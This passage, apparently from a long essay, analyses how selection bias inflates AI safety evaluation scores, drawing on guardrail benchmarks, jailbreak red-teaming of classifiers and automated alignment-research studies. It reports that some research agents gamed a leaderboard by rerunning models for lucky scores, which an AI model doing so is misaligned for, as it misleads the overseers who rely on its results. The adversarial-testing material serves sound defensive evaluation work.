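Few published studies report all three scores. If R is missing, the size of the test still limits how much luck can raise the winning score. On average, luck adds about 1.5 standard errors to the score of the best of ten equally good options, and 2.5 to the best of 100. A drop far larger than this needs another explanation.

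### Self-improvement loops

Some AI systems improve by trial and error. A language model rewrites its own instructions, scores the new versions on a small test and keeps the best. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much of the improvement in such scores is real. Their loop has four steps:

1. The model reads its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions.
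2. Each new version answers the questions in a small selection set.
3. If the best new version scores higher than the current instruction, it replaces it. Hu and Tang call this rule greedy acceptance.
4. The loop repeats, usually 20 times, with the same selection set.

The tasks were sorting questions by answer type (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). None of these is a safety task, but a team that tunes a filter's instructions against a set of attack prompts follows the same steps.

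Hu and Tang then scored the surviving instruction on 600 held-out questions from the same pool. Because both sets contain the same kind of question, the gap between the two scores comes from selection luck rather than transfer error. They wrote down their hypotheses before starting the main study, which had eight runs per condition. The table gives the study's results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points. The models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

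| Model and task | Gap, 16 questions | Gap, 64 questions | Gap, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The gap was 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points with 256. In theory, 16 times as many questions should shrink the gap by a factor of 4 if all the new versions are equally good. If the versions differ by much more than the errors, the factor should approach 16, because a larger test also makes it less likely that errors will change which version wins. The observed factors ranged from 4 on the maths problems to about 13 on TREC.

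On Banking77, loops with 16 questions raised their own score by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. A newer model that started from an already good instruction showed the same pattern. In the first four runs on each task, the 16-question loops' own score rose by 12.5 points on TREC while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points, and it rose by 14.1 points on Banking77 while held-out accuracy did not change.

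One reason is that most rewrites made the instruction worse. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the instruction they would have replaced, depending on the model and task. When few options are truly better, a high score is more likely to be due to luck. Reusing the questions also lets the error from luck build up. With 16 questions, the current instruction's score was 7.6 points too high on average in the first three rounds and 13.6 points too high from the eleventh round on.

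Existing tools have the same weakness. GEPA, a program that automatically improves prompts, selects prompts by their score on a validation set. With 16 validation questions, it showed a gain of 18.8 points on Banking77, but the gain on held-out questions was 1.2 points. With 256 validation questions, the validation and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points. GEPA's developers publish results on separate test sets, so this is a concern for people who rely on the validation score, not for the published gains.

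Hu and Tang tried two ways of correcting the gain that a loop reports. One shrinks each new version's lead over the others from its round, using a weight that the loop estimates from its own results. The other scores only the starting and current instructions on questions that the loop has never used. The table shows the average and typical (root-mean-square) errors in the reported gain for loops with 16 selection questions.

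| Estimate of the loop's total gain | Average error | Typical error | Extra answers to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own score | +10.8 points | 15.5 points | 0 |
| The same score after shrinkage | +0.7 points | 10.7 points | 0 |
| Held-out test with 64 questions | 0.0 points | 5.7 points | 128 |

Shrinkage removed nearly all the average error at no extra cost. But it corrected too much on TREC, where the early gains were large and real, and too little on the other two tasks, so its average error within a single setting ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Part of the remaining error comes from luck that all the versions share because they are tested on the same questions, so comparing the versions cannot reveal it. The 64-question test cost about a tenth as much as the loop, but its typical error is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points.

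A better forecast did not lead to better choices. The shrinkage formula implies a stricter rule for accepting changes. If new versions change accuracy by m on average, with a standard deviation of τ, and the measured change has a standard error of σ, the posterior mean is positive only when the measured gain exceeds

−m × σ² / τ².

In a pilot run on TREC, later rewrites lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 9.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the standard error is 8 points, a new version should need a lead of about 12 points, or two of the 16 questions, to be accepted. Greedy acceptance requires a lead of only one question.

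Over whole runs, however, a rule of this kind finished an average of 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above. Choosing a version on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half finished 1.6 points below greedy acceptance. Requiring a statistically significant improvement lost 7 to 12 points of real gain on TREC, because almost no improvement reached significance with 16 questions.

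The stricter rules helped with isolated decisions on fresh questions. In a loop that reuses its questions, however, the current instruction already has an inflated score, so greedy acceptance may be stricter than it looks. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in, and their results are consistent with it but do not prove it. Using more questions improved the real result on TREC but not on the maths problems, and it cost 16 times as much.

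### Guardrail models

A larger test almost eliminates selection luck, but the winning score can still be a very poor forecast. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The table shows the share of prompts that each of nine models classified correctly. The right-hand column covers the harmless prompts from both sets.

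| Guardrail model | Public prompts | New prompts | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 66.2% | 27.6% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron Safety (8B) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 89.8% |
| LlamaGuard 3 (1B) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 95.9% |
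| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |

Qwen3Guard fell by 57.2 points. The standard error of its public score is

√(0.91 × 0.09 / 1300) = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points.

If all ten models had been equally good, with independent errors, the winner's score would have been too high by an average of 1.54 × 0.8, or 1.2 points. Even if similar prompts cut the number of independent cases to a fifth, the figure would be less than 3 points. Qwen3Guard led by 3.9 points, about three times the standard error of the difference, so it probably was the best of these models on prompts of this kind. Luck therefore explains at most a point or two of the drop.

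The new test's small size doesn't explain the drop either. The 33.8% score has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so the true drop is between roughly 49 and 65 points.

Nor does the mix of prompts explain it. The public set includes several hundred harmless prompts, while 135 of the 145 new ones are harmful. Young also reports that Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all the harmful prompts. Combining this figure with the others implies that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones. (The exact mix is uncertain, because Young's counts by source add up to 100 more prompts than his stated total.)

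The average score of the nine models fell by 32 points, from 69% to 37%, so the new prompts were much harder for all of them. Qwen3Guard's score fell by 25 points more than the average. This extra drop is an example of the optimizer's curse arising from transfer error, since Qwen3Guard came first partly because the public prompts suited it unusually well.

One possible reason is that its training data included some of the public prompts. Young suggests this but says he can't prove it, because the new prompts also differ from the public ones in style.

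Qwen3Guard came fifth of the nine models on the new prompts. The correlation between the models' public and new scores is only about 0.2, so the public ranking was a poor guide to the new one. Granite Guardian 3.3, which allowed 88% of harmless prompts, beat Qwen3Guard by 13 points. That gap is a fairer measure of the regret from choosing Qwen3Guard than the 17-point gap to LlamaGuard 3 (1B), which came first with 51.0% but blocked more than a third of harmless prompts. A filter can score high on the new set without distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, since one that blocked everything would have scored 93%.

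A buyer who switched to LlamaGuard 3, the top scorer on the new prompts, would face the optimizer's curse again, this time on a smaller test. LlamaGuard 3's score has a standard error of about 4 points. If all nine models were equally good, the highest score could be about 6 points too high on average.

Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how little their scores fall on new prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 does best by that measure, with a drop of 6.5 points. But a model with a low public score has less room to fall, so the score on new prompts, together with the share of harmless prompts allowed, is a better guide.

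The 57-point drop compares two tests, so it doesn't measure transfer error in live use. Young's team wrote the new prompts and may have favoured attacks they expected to work, in which case real attacks would be easier to catch. *AgentDoG* (2026), which introduces a rival guard model, found a similar weakness when it tested guard models on records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. Most existing guard models had learned from single prompts or short conversations, and they did much worse than general-purpose models. ShieldGemma caught fewer than 10% of the unsafe records.

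### From a small experiment to a production model

Transfer error can be harder to predict for a training method than for a filter, because developers often look for methods on small models and then apply them to much larger ones. Anthropic tried this in a study of weak-to-strong supervision, which trains a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

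Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. A result of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it reached the best possible score despite the teacher's mistakes.

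The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent a combined 800 hours inventing and testing methods, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

The 0.97 is the highest of many scores, and the agents could submit results for scoring as often as they liked. Some exploited random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run. Training the same method with different seeds produces slightly different models. In the most extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues remark that unlimited scoring in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which people use to choose between methods.

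A rough calculation shows how much luck could matter. Suppose the weak teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 80%, and the test has 1,000 questions. A student that scores 75% has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is 0.07 of the 20-point gap. The highest-scoring of 100 equally good methods would then appear to recover about 0.17 more of the gap than it really did. That error is substantial but far smaller than the 0.74 difference between the agents and the researchers.

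Results on other tasks also suggest that most of the improvement was real. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a news page about the study, the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on programming. If its score of 0.97 had come mainly from lucky seeds, it would not have done so well on new datasets. The second method the researchers tried recovered 0.75 on maths but made programming results worse. The differences between tasks therefore look like transfer error. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relies on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much less accurate for programming than for maths.

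The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within random error. Since this was the best of the configurations they tried, even this small gain is probably a slight overestimate.

The trial shows that one good method failed to transfer, but it provides no evidence about how the 0.97 method would have performed. Anthropic's news page says that the researchers transferred the agents' most effective method, but the technical post calls it one of the top-performing ideas and gives its earlier score as 0.78. The 0.78 and 0.5 results also use different scales, since the first is a share of a gap and the second is a number of points.

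The method estimates which of the weak teacher's labels are wrong by checking how strongly the untrained strong model prefers one reply to the other. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to these preferences, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They had measured the preferences in only one simple way, by making the model choose A or B immediately, and they suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. They also conclude that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents used to develop them.

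If this explanation is right, the failure was almost entirely transfer error. Testing the 0.78 method on more chatbot replies would not have predicted it, but first checking whether the production model had strong enough preferences might have.

### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

Anthropic's next study of this kind used separate data for choosing and testing methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix, one at a time. The problems included deception, flattery of users (sycophancy), obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection) and making claims that a source doesn't support.

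Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes applying it to a small model and received a score, which the other agents could also see. The score combined results from three to five public benchmarks. Each result was the method's improvement over the untrained model, divided by the improvement needed for a perfect score. Across the ten problems, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

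The researchers evaluated the methods in three stages:

1. **Selection.** A leaderboard ranked all the methods for a problem by their combined score.
2. **Validation.** From the leading methods, the researchers picked the one with the highest score on another benchmark, which the agents had never seen.
3. **Test.** They ran the chosen method through Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour in another. They also applied it to larger models.

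The winning score from the selection stage is too high on average, and the chosen method's validation score can be slightly too high, since it is the highest of a few. The Petri audits were a held-out test, because nobody used them to choose these methods. The researchers also reported how each leaderboard's top method performed on the unseen benchmark, which was also a held-out test because it didn't affect which method led the leaderboard.

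The chosen methods largely worked outside the benchmarks used to select them. For all ten problems, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods reduced the bad behaviour for almost every problem and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method but could not test and revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues warn that selection biases the agents' best score upwards, because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

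To estimate how large this bias could be, suppose a method raises a model's score from 50% to 75% on each of four benchmarks, closing half of each 50-point gap. The real benchmarks had about 200 questions on average, which would give each score a standard error of 3.1 points, or 6.1% of the gap. Averaging the four benchmarks would halve the error to 3.1% of the gap. The best of 150 equally good methods would score about 2.65 standard errors too high, so it would seem to close about 58% of the gap instead of 50%. The methods shared their test questions and differed in quality, which would reduce the bias, but randomness in training and grading would add to it.

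According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. An error of 8 points would hardly change the conclusion at 96%, but it would be almost a third of the 26% they closed on sycophancy. On deception, the agents closed 82% of the gap in one run and an average of 85% over several. That average is still biased upwards because it uses the highest score from each run.

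Some agents deliberately sought lucky scores. An automated monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The test questions stayed the same, so scores could vary only because of the model's answers and the grading. One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but the researchers did not report any of the flagged attempts as a winning method. Removing the flagged attempts doesn't remove the selection bias, because an agent that honestly tries 20 minor variations of a method also gets about 20 chances of a lucky score.

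The full report on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, also examines how well the leaderboard predicted the Petri results. For two problems, the researchers audited four methods from different positions on the leaderboard. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
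| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom 1% of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom 10% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The leaderboard clearly separated poor methods from average ones, but the winner was only slightly safer than the middle method on prompt injection and no safer on deception. Much of the order in the top half may have been due to luck, or the best methods may have made gains that were specific to the benchmarks. The differences could also be real but too small to detect with 100 audits per method. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because they audited only four methods for each problem.

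Another experiment shows transfer error more directly. One team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark instead of three. When the researchers retrained the team's winning method from scratch, it closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on the two benchmarks the team had not used. The negative figure means that training made the model worse. A lucky run cannot explain the high score, because it recurred in a new training run, and the method had mostly been fitted to one benchmark's version of the problem.

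The result was similar for jailbreaks. Three teams each made progress on a different benchmark, but on benchmarks they had not used, their winning methods changed the score by less than 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using several different benchmarks to score methods therefore probably did more to make the main results hold up than adding more similar questions would have.

The winning methods may reduce the model's general ability more than it appears. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced this ability, but the test of following instructions had only 200 questions, so a method could lose up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass. All ten winning methods scored lower than the untrained model on this test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop was statistically significant, but ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute to chance. Methods were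 also more likely to pass if their measured drop happened to be small, so the true drops are probably somewhat larger on average.

The researchers also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a production model. Agents running the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because in this trial the agents used Petri to choose the best set, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

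## What safety teams should do differently

A team that has to buy one of several equally expensive safeguards can tolerate an inflated score, as long as the best safeguard still ranks first. The inflation does harm when the team also uses the score to decide whether to release a model, to state the residual risk, or to judge whether it still needs its other safeguards.

### How a small error becomes a large one

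As in the example of ten equally good filters, a small error in the share of harmful attempts stopped can mean a large error in the residual risk. If a safeguard is supposed to stop 98% of harmful attempts but stops only 95%, then 5% get through instead of 2%, and the residual risk is 2.5 times the stated figure.

An error of this size can reverse a release decision. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example argues that its safeguards keep expected large-scale harm below a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is $3 million a year and the expected harm without safeguards is $100 million. If the safeguards prevent 98% of that harm, $2 million remains and the developer releases the model, but if they prevent only 95%, $5 million remains and the developer should not release it.

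A team can get a score of 98% just by testing enough variants of a filter. Suppose every variant truly stops 95% of attempts, and the team tests each one on 200 new prompts. A single variant has a 2.6% chance of scoring 98% or more. The chance that at least one does is 24% with ten variants and 55% with 30.

Estimation errors multiply when a company stacks safeguards. If two independent layers are each estimated to stop 90% of attempts, 1% should get through both. If each layer actually stops 80%, 4% get through, four times as many. With three layers, the figures are 0.1% and 0.8%. If each layer was chosen because it won its own comparison, all the estimates are probably too optimistic.

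Layers are also rarely independent, because an attack that fools one is more likely to fool the next. If each layer truly stops 80% and their failures have a correlation of 0.3, the share that gets through both is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.088, or 8.8%.

Developers try to reduce this correlation. For this reason, OpenAI trained its model to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues found that a detector that reads the guarded model's internal activity agreed less with an external classifier than two external classifiers did with each other. Combining the two kinds of detector also stopped more attacks. But a company can't assume the correlation is zero, so it should test the layers together instead of multiplying their separate scores. A joint test can also reveal faults in the connections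 between layers. Cunningham and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs sometimes worked as jailbreaks even though the classifiers were sound.

An inflated score for one safeguard also makes the others look less useful. Suppose users make 10,000 harmful attempts a year, each successful attempt does $5,000 of damage, and an older safeguard stops half of whatever gets past a new filter. The older safeguard prevents $0.5 million of damage a year if the filter stops 98% of attempts (100 more stopped), and $1.25 million if the filter stops 95% (250 more stopped). A company that believes the 98% figure will drop the older safeguard to save its annual cost of $0.8 million. If the true figure is 95%, the company will lose $0.45 million a year.

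### A procedure for safeguards A to E

The company in the invented example could protect itself in five steps:

1. Record every candidate and every discarded variant, with its score.
2. Estimate a standard error for each score.
3. Shrink each score towards the prior mean.
4. Retest the two or three leading safeguards on new attacks.
5. Choose one, test it on cases that played no part in the earlier steps, and state the residual risk from that test alone.

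The record of variants can change the ranking. Suppose A's 52% was the best score among six versions of one method, and the other five scored 40%, 35%, 31%, 28% and 24%. With a standard error of 15 points, luck alone could produce that spread. If the six versions are equally good, the best estimate for A is their average of 35%, with a standard error of 6.1 points. Shrinking that average gives 33.6% instead of 36.8%, so A falls behind C as well as B. A new threshold or a reworded instruction counts as a variant if the team saw its score before deciding whether to keep it.

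The standard error should reflect the number of independent cases. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test in which the company's classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples, made by disguising 25 biology questions with various known jailbreaks. The usual formula, which assumes the examples are independent, gives a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. If all the versions of a question were blocked or got through together, the standard error would be 1.1 points, several times the 0.3% that got through. The correct figure is probably between the two, since some disguises work better than others.

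After shrinkage, B leads with 41.2%, followed by A with 36.8% and C with 36.4%. The company should retest the leaders on the same attacks under the same rules. Cunningham and colleagues raised the top prize for red-teamers and replaced four of the eight target questions between testing their earlier and later systems, so some of the difference in vulnerability rates between those systems may come from the changes to the test.

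Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that they don't share blind spots. It also gives the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the red team does. This biases the safeguard's score downwards, but a cautious figure is appropriate when reporting residual risk.

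The last step needs its own cases because the company used the retest to choose the winner, which again makes the winner's score too high on average. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on systems that act on a prediction only when their confidence is high enough, separates its data in a similar way. It builds eight candidate designs on one set, chooses among them on a second and certifies the result on a third, so a bad choice can make the system less useful but can't invalidate the certificate.

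Suppose the company chooses B, and B stops 164 of 400 new attempts. The company should then report a residual risk of 59%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 64%. This estimate does not use the original score of 44%.

A very effective filter needs a larger final test, because failures are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that no more than 2% of attempts get through takes at least 149 attempts, and the filter has to stop every one. A filter that actually lets through 1% has only a 22% chance of doing that. A team that plans a test this small will often see a good filter fail and be tempted to try again on new prompts, which would turn the final test into another round of selection.

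### What a retest of A is worth

The company has made only about 11 attempts against A. Roughly 90 more would cut the standard error from 15 points to 5, the same as B's. The company can calculate the value of this retest before running it, using the original prior with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points:

1. A's corrected estimate is 36.8%, and the variance of its true value around that estimate is 69.
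2. After the retest, this variance will be 20.
3. The difference of 49 is the variance of the change in A's corrected estimate. The estimate will therefore move by an amount with a standard deviation, s, of 7.0 points.
4. B leads by 4.4 points, so z, the lead divided by s, is 0.63. A has a 26% chance of overtaking B, which it will do if it scores above 43% in the retest.
5. The average gain is s × [φ(z) − z × Φ(−z)], where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ(−z) is the probability of a value below −z. This comes to 1.1 points.

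In 74% of cases the company buys B, as it would have anyway, and gains nothing. In the other 26% it switches to A and gains 4.3 points on average.

The same calculation shows where to spend the testing budget. The table gives the value of a retest of the same size for each safeguard, if the company retests only that one.

| Safeguard (invented) | Corrected estimate | Chance that the retest changes the choice | Average gain |
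|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36.8% | 26% | 1.12 points |
| B | 41.2% | 6% | 0.08 points |
| C | 36.4% | 5% | 0.06 points |
| D | 32.4% | 0.1% | less than 0.01 points |
| E | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.01 points |

A and C have almost the same corrected estimate, but retesting A is worth about 20 times as much because the company knows much less about it. Retesting both A and B costs twice as much and raises the average gain only to about 1.3 points. If the company buys B, it still needs a final test so that the company can state the residual risk.

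If stopping another percentage point of attempts is worth $50,000 a year, retesting A is worth about $56,000 for each year the company uses the safeguard. The retest would cost about $45,000 at $500 per red-team attempt, so it would pay for itself within a year. If a point is worth $20,000, the retest is worth about $22,000 a year and takes two years to pay for itself. Even a perfect evaluation of A would gain only 1.6 points on average, so at $50,000 a point, the company should never pay more than about $78,000 per year of use to evaluate A.

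The type of test matters too. Suppose all the scores also have a transfer error of 10 points. Then 90 more attempts of the old kind are worth about 1.3 points, while 90 attempts that accurately represent real use are worth about 2.5.

### What developers report about selection

Recent safeguard reports often describe tests that the developer kept separate from training. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that had not generated any training data. After it finished training GPT-6 Astra, the company also built two tests of whether the model respects restrictions. In one, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around a warning in 64% of trials, and Astra did so in 19%.

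The fixed jailbreak tests show that the way prompts are selected can also distort a comparison. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology attacks (95% interval, 95.6% to 98.7%), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. OpenAI explains that the attackers were told to defeat its earlier models, so low scores for those models were expected. Astra's score may be a reasonable estimate for attacks of this kind, but its 91-point improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is probably larger than it would be on attacks chosen without regard to either model.

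An outside test by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave a less favourable figure, with Astra and its safeguards refusing 82.9% of the requests they should have refused. In OpenAI's own tests of the model without the additional safeguards, 97.0% of responses to dual-use biology requests and 99.8% of responses to severe ones were safe. The gap does not measure selection luck, because the tests used different requests and a response can be safe without being a refusal. But the failure rate was 17.1% in SecureBio's test and at most 3.0% in OpenAI's, so a statement of residual risk also has to say what counts as a failure.

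Anthropic also says in its 2025 report that its largest red-teaming exercises tested earlier classifiers, and that there is no guarantee the deployed ones are as robust. On one set of past attacks, the earlier system blocked 93.1% and the release candidate 98.3%. This is encouraging, but the test reused old attacks instead of having people try to defeat the new system. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues ran an estimated 1,736 hours of new red-teaming on their final design. That red-teaming played no part in their earlier choice of how much weight to give each detector in a combined score. They made that choice using their test set, which biases the combined score on that set slightly upwards.

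Counts of discarded variants are harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues describe four complete systems and several experiments with individual components, but don't say how many versions they tried in total. Neither the published version of Anthropic's report nor the safeguards chapter of OpenAI's system card gives a count. The clearest example of such a count comes from research on training methods, where Chen and colleagues report between 44 and 221 attempts for each alignment failure. Their agents had to describe each method before seeing its result.

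### Which advice researchers have tested on AI systems

The best-supported advice is to report a held-out score. Hu and Tang found that a small held-out test removed the average bias from the gains reported by their self-improvement loops. They also tested MIPROv2, a program that searches a fixed set of candidate instructions for the best one. When it used 16 questions to choose instructions for sorting bank customers' messages, its scores implied a gain of 5 points, but the chosen instructions did 1.6 points worse than the original on held-out questions. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a similar case in question answering, where an optimiser accepted one of 20 edits. That edit raised the selection score from 0.620 to 0.776 but lowered the held-out score by 0.032. In another run, on maths problems, both scores rose, so a higher selection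 score can reflect a real improvement.

Evidence that more testing leads to better choices is mixed. On the task of sorting questions by answer type, MIPROv2 gained 11.4 points on held-out questions when it used 256 questions to select among candidates, and 5.8 when it used 16. The larger set gave better results in all five pairs of runs. But GEPA, which generates new candidates as it runs, did not gain more from a larger set. With the same total budget, it could explore 91 candidates using 16 questions, but only nine using 256. A safety team with a fixed budget also has to choose between testing more safeguards and testing a few of them well.

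Shrinkage corrected the average forecast in Hu and Tang's loops, but neither a Bayesian acceptance rule nor a separate confirmation step reliably improved the final choice. The confirmation step's effect ranged from a gain of 2.1 points in one setting to a loss of 6.4 in another. One likely reason, given in *Available Guardrails*, is that splitting the data helps only if the reduction in bias outweighs the drawbacks of smaller samples.

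These experiments involved ordinary language tasks, and their loops reused the same questions many times. A company avoids that reuse if it compares five finished safeguards once and retests the leaders on new attacks. So the advice to shrink scores before such a choice, record discarded variants and calculate the value of a retest comes from the general theory and the invented figures, not from trials with competing safeguards.

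### Objections in practice

Time pressure is a good reason to postpone a retest, but it doesn't make the winning score a reliable forecast. The company can install B immediately and retest A while B is running. Waiting a month for the retest with no safeguard in place would lose a twelfth of B's annual benefit, or 3.4 points. The retest gains 1.1 points a year on average, so it would take about three years to make up for the delay. Automated tests may cause little delay. Anthropic reports that it can train a classifier against newly discovered jailbreaks in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, although deployment can take days longer.

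A company may also have too few comparable safeguards to form a prior. That makes the shrunken estimates doubtful, but it doesn't affect the final held-out test, which doesn't use a prior. Retesting A also makes the choice less dependent on the prior, because A and B then have the same standard error. The value of the retest still depends on the prior. It is 0.1 points if true values have a standard deviation of 5 points and 3.9 points if the standard deviation is 20 points, so a company that can't rule out the wider prior has a stronger reason to retest.

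Attackers who adapt after the test are a more serious problem, because even a perfect held-out test measures only the attacks in it. In Cunningham and colleagues' bounty programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Splitting attacks by date instead of at random partly helps. Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half of about 16,000 red-team prompts and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This split imitates future attacks better than a random one, which could put near-copies of an attack in both halves. But the later attackers had been trying to defeat the old classifier, so the test could not measure how attackers would respond to the new one.

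SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its test change from one day to the next, which it takes as evidence that companies are modifying their safeguards. Any statement of residual risk should therefore give the version and the date of the test, and the company should test again after any major change. GovAI likewise recommends that developers report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge.

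Finally, shrinkage could lead a company to reject a promising new safeguard because its first trial was small. The company should use the corrected ranking to choose what to buy now, and the value of a retest to choose what to keep studying. A comes second in the corrected ranking but is by far the most valuable safeguard to retest. The company could also run A silently alongside B, so that A flags requests without blocking them. Cunningham and colleagues ran their production version this way on live traffic for a month to measure how often it would refuse users. A silent run can't show how attackers would respond to being blocked, but it tests A on real requests while B continues to protect the model.

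## What regulators should ask for and how they should weigh it

The optimizer's curse can mislead a regulator that compares several safeguards itself and requires developers to use the most cost-effective one. The regulator can then use the same corrections as the company in the earlier examples. The curse can also mislead a regulator that has to judge a developer's claim about a safeguard the developer has already chosen. This is harder, because the regulator sees the winning score but not the losing scores, or even how many there were.

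Applying the optimizer's curse to AI regulation is an inference from general theory rather than a finding about how AI regulators have performed.

### Reading a single reported score

Suppose a developer reports that its filter stopped 95% of harmful attempts in a test, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the developer tested only this filter, 95% is an unbiased estimate. If it tested ten equally good filters and reported only the highest score, that score is too high by an average of 1.54 standard errors, or 3.1 points.

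| Filters tested (invented) | Expected true value if all are equally good | Attempts that get through, per 10,000 | Expected true value if the filters differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 500 | 95.0% |
| 4 | 92.9% | about 710 | 93.5% |
| 10 | 91.9% | about 810 | 92.8% |

In the right-hand column, the filters' true values have a standard deviation τ of 2 points. The correction is smaller because the winner probably earned part of its lead. With a standard error of σ, it is

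e × σ² / √(σ² + τ²),

where e is 1.03 for four filters and 1.54 for ten.

These figures apply to a regulator with no other evidence of how good such filters are. A regulator with a reliable prior would shrink the score towards the prior mean, and the number of filters tested would add no information, as Dawid pointed out. Regulators will rarely have such a prior for a new kind of safeguard, so it is useful for them to know how many filters were tested.

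Selection can also happen twice. Suppose four developers each submit the highest-scoring of ten equally good filters, and the regulator bases its standard on the highest-scoring submission. That filter's score is the highest of 40 and will be about 2.2 standard errors too high on average. If it scored 95%, its true value is probably nearer 91%, and a rule requiring every filter to stop 95% of attempts would set a standard that no developer had met.

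Testing more filters also makes it more likely that one will reach a pass mark by luck. If every filter truly stops 93% of attempts, the chance that at least one scores 95% or more in this test is 16% with one filter, 50% with four and 82% with ten.

### The test of gross disproportion

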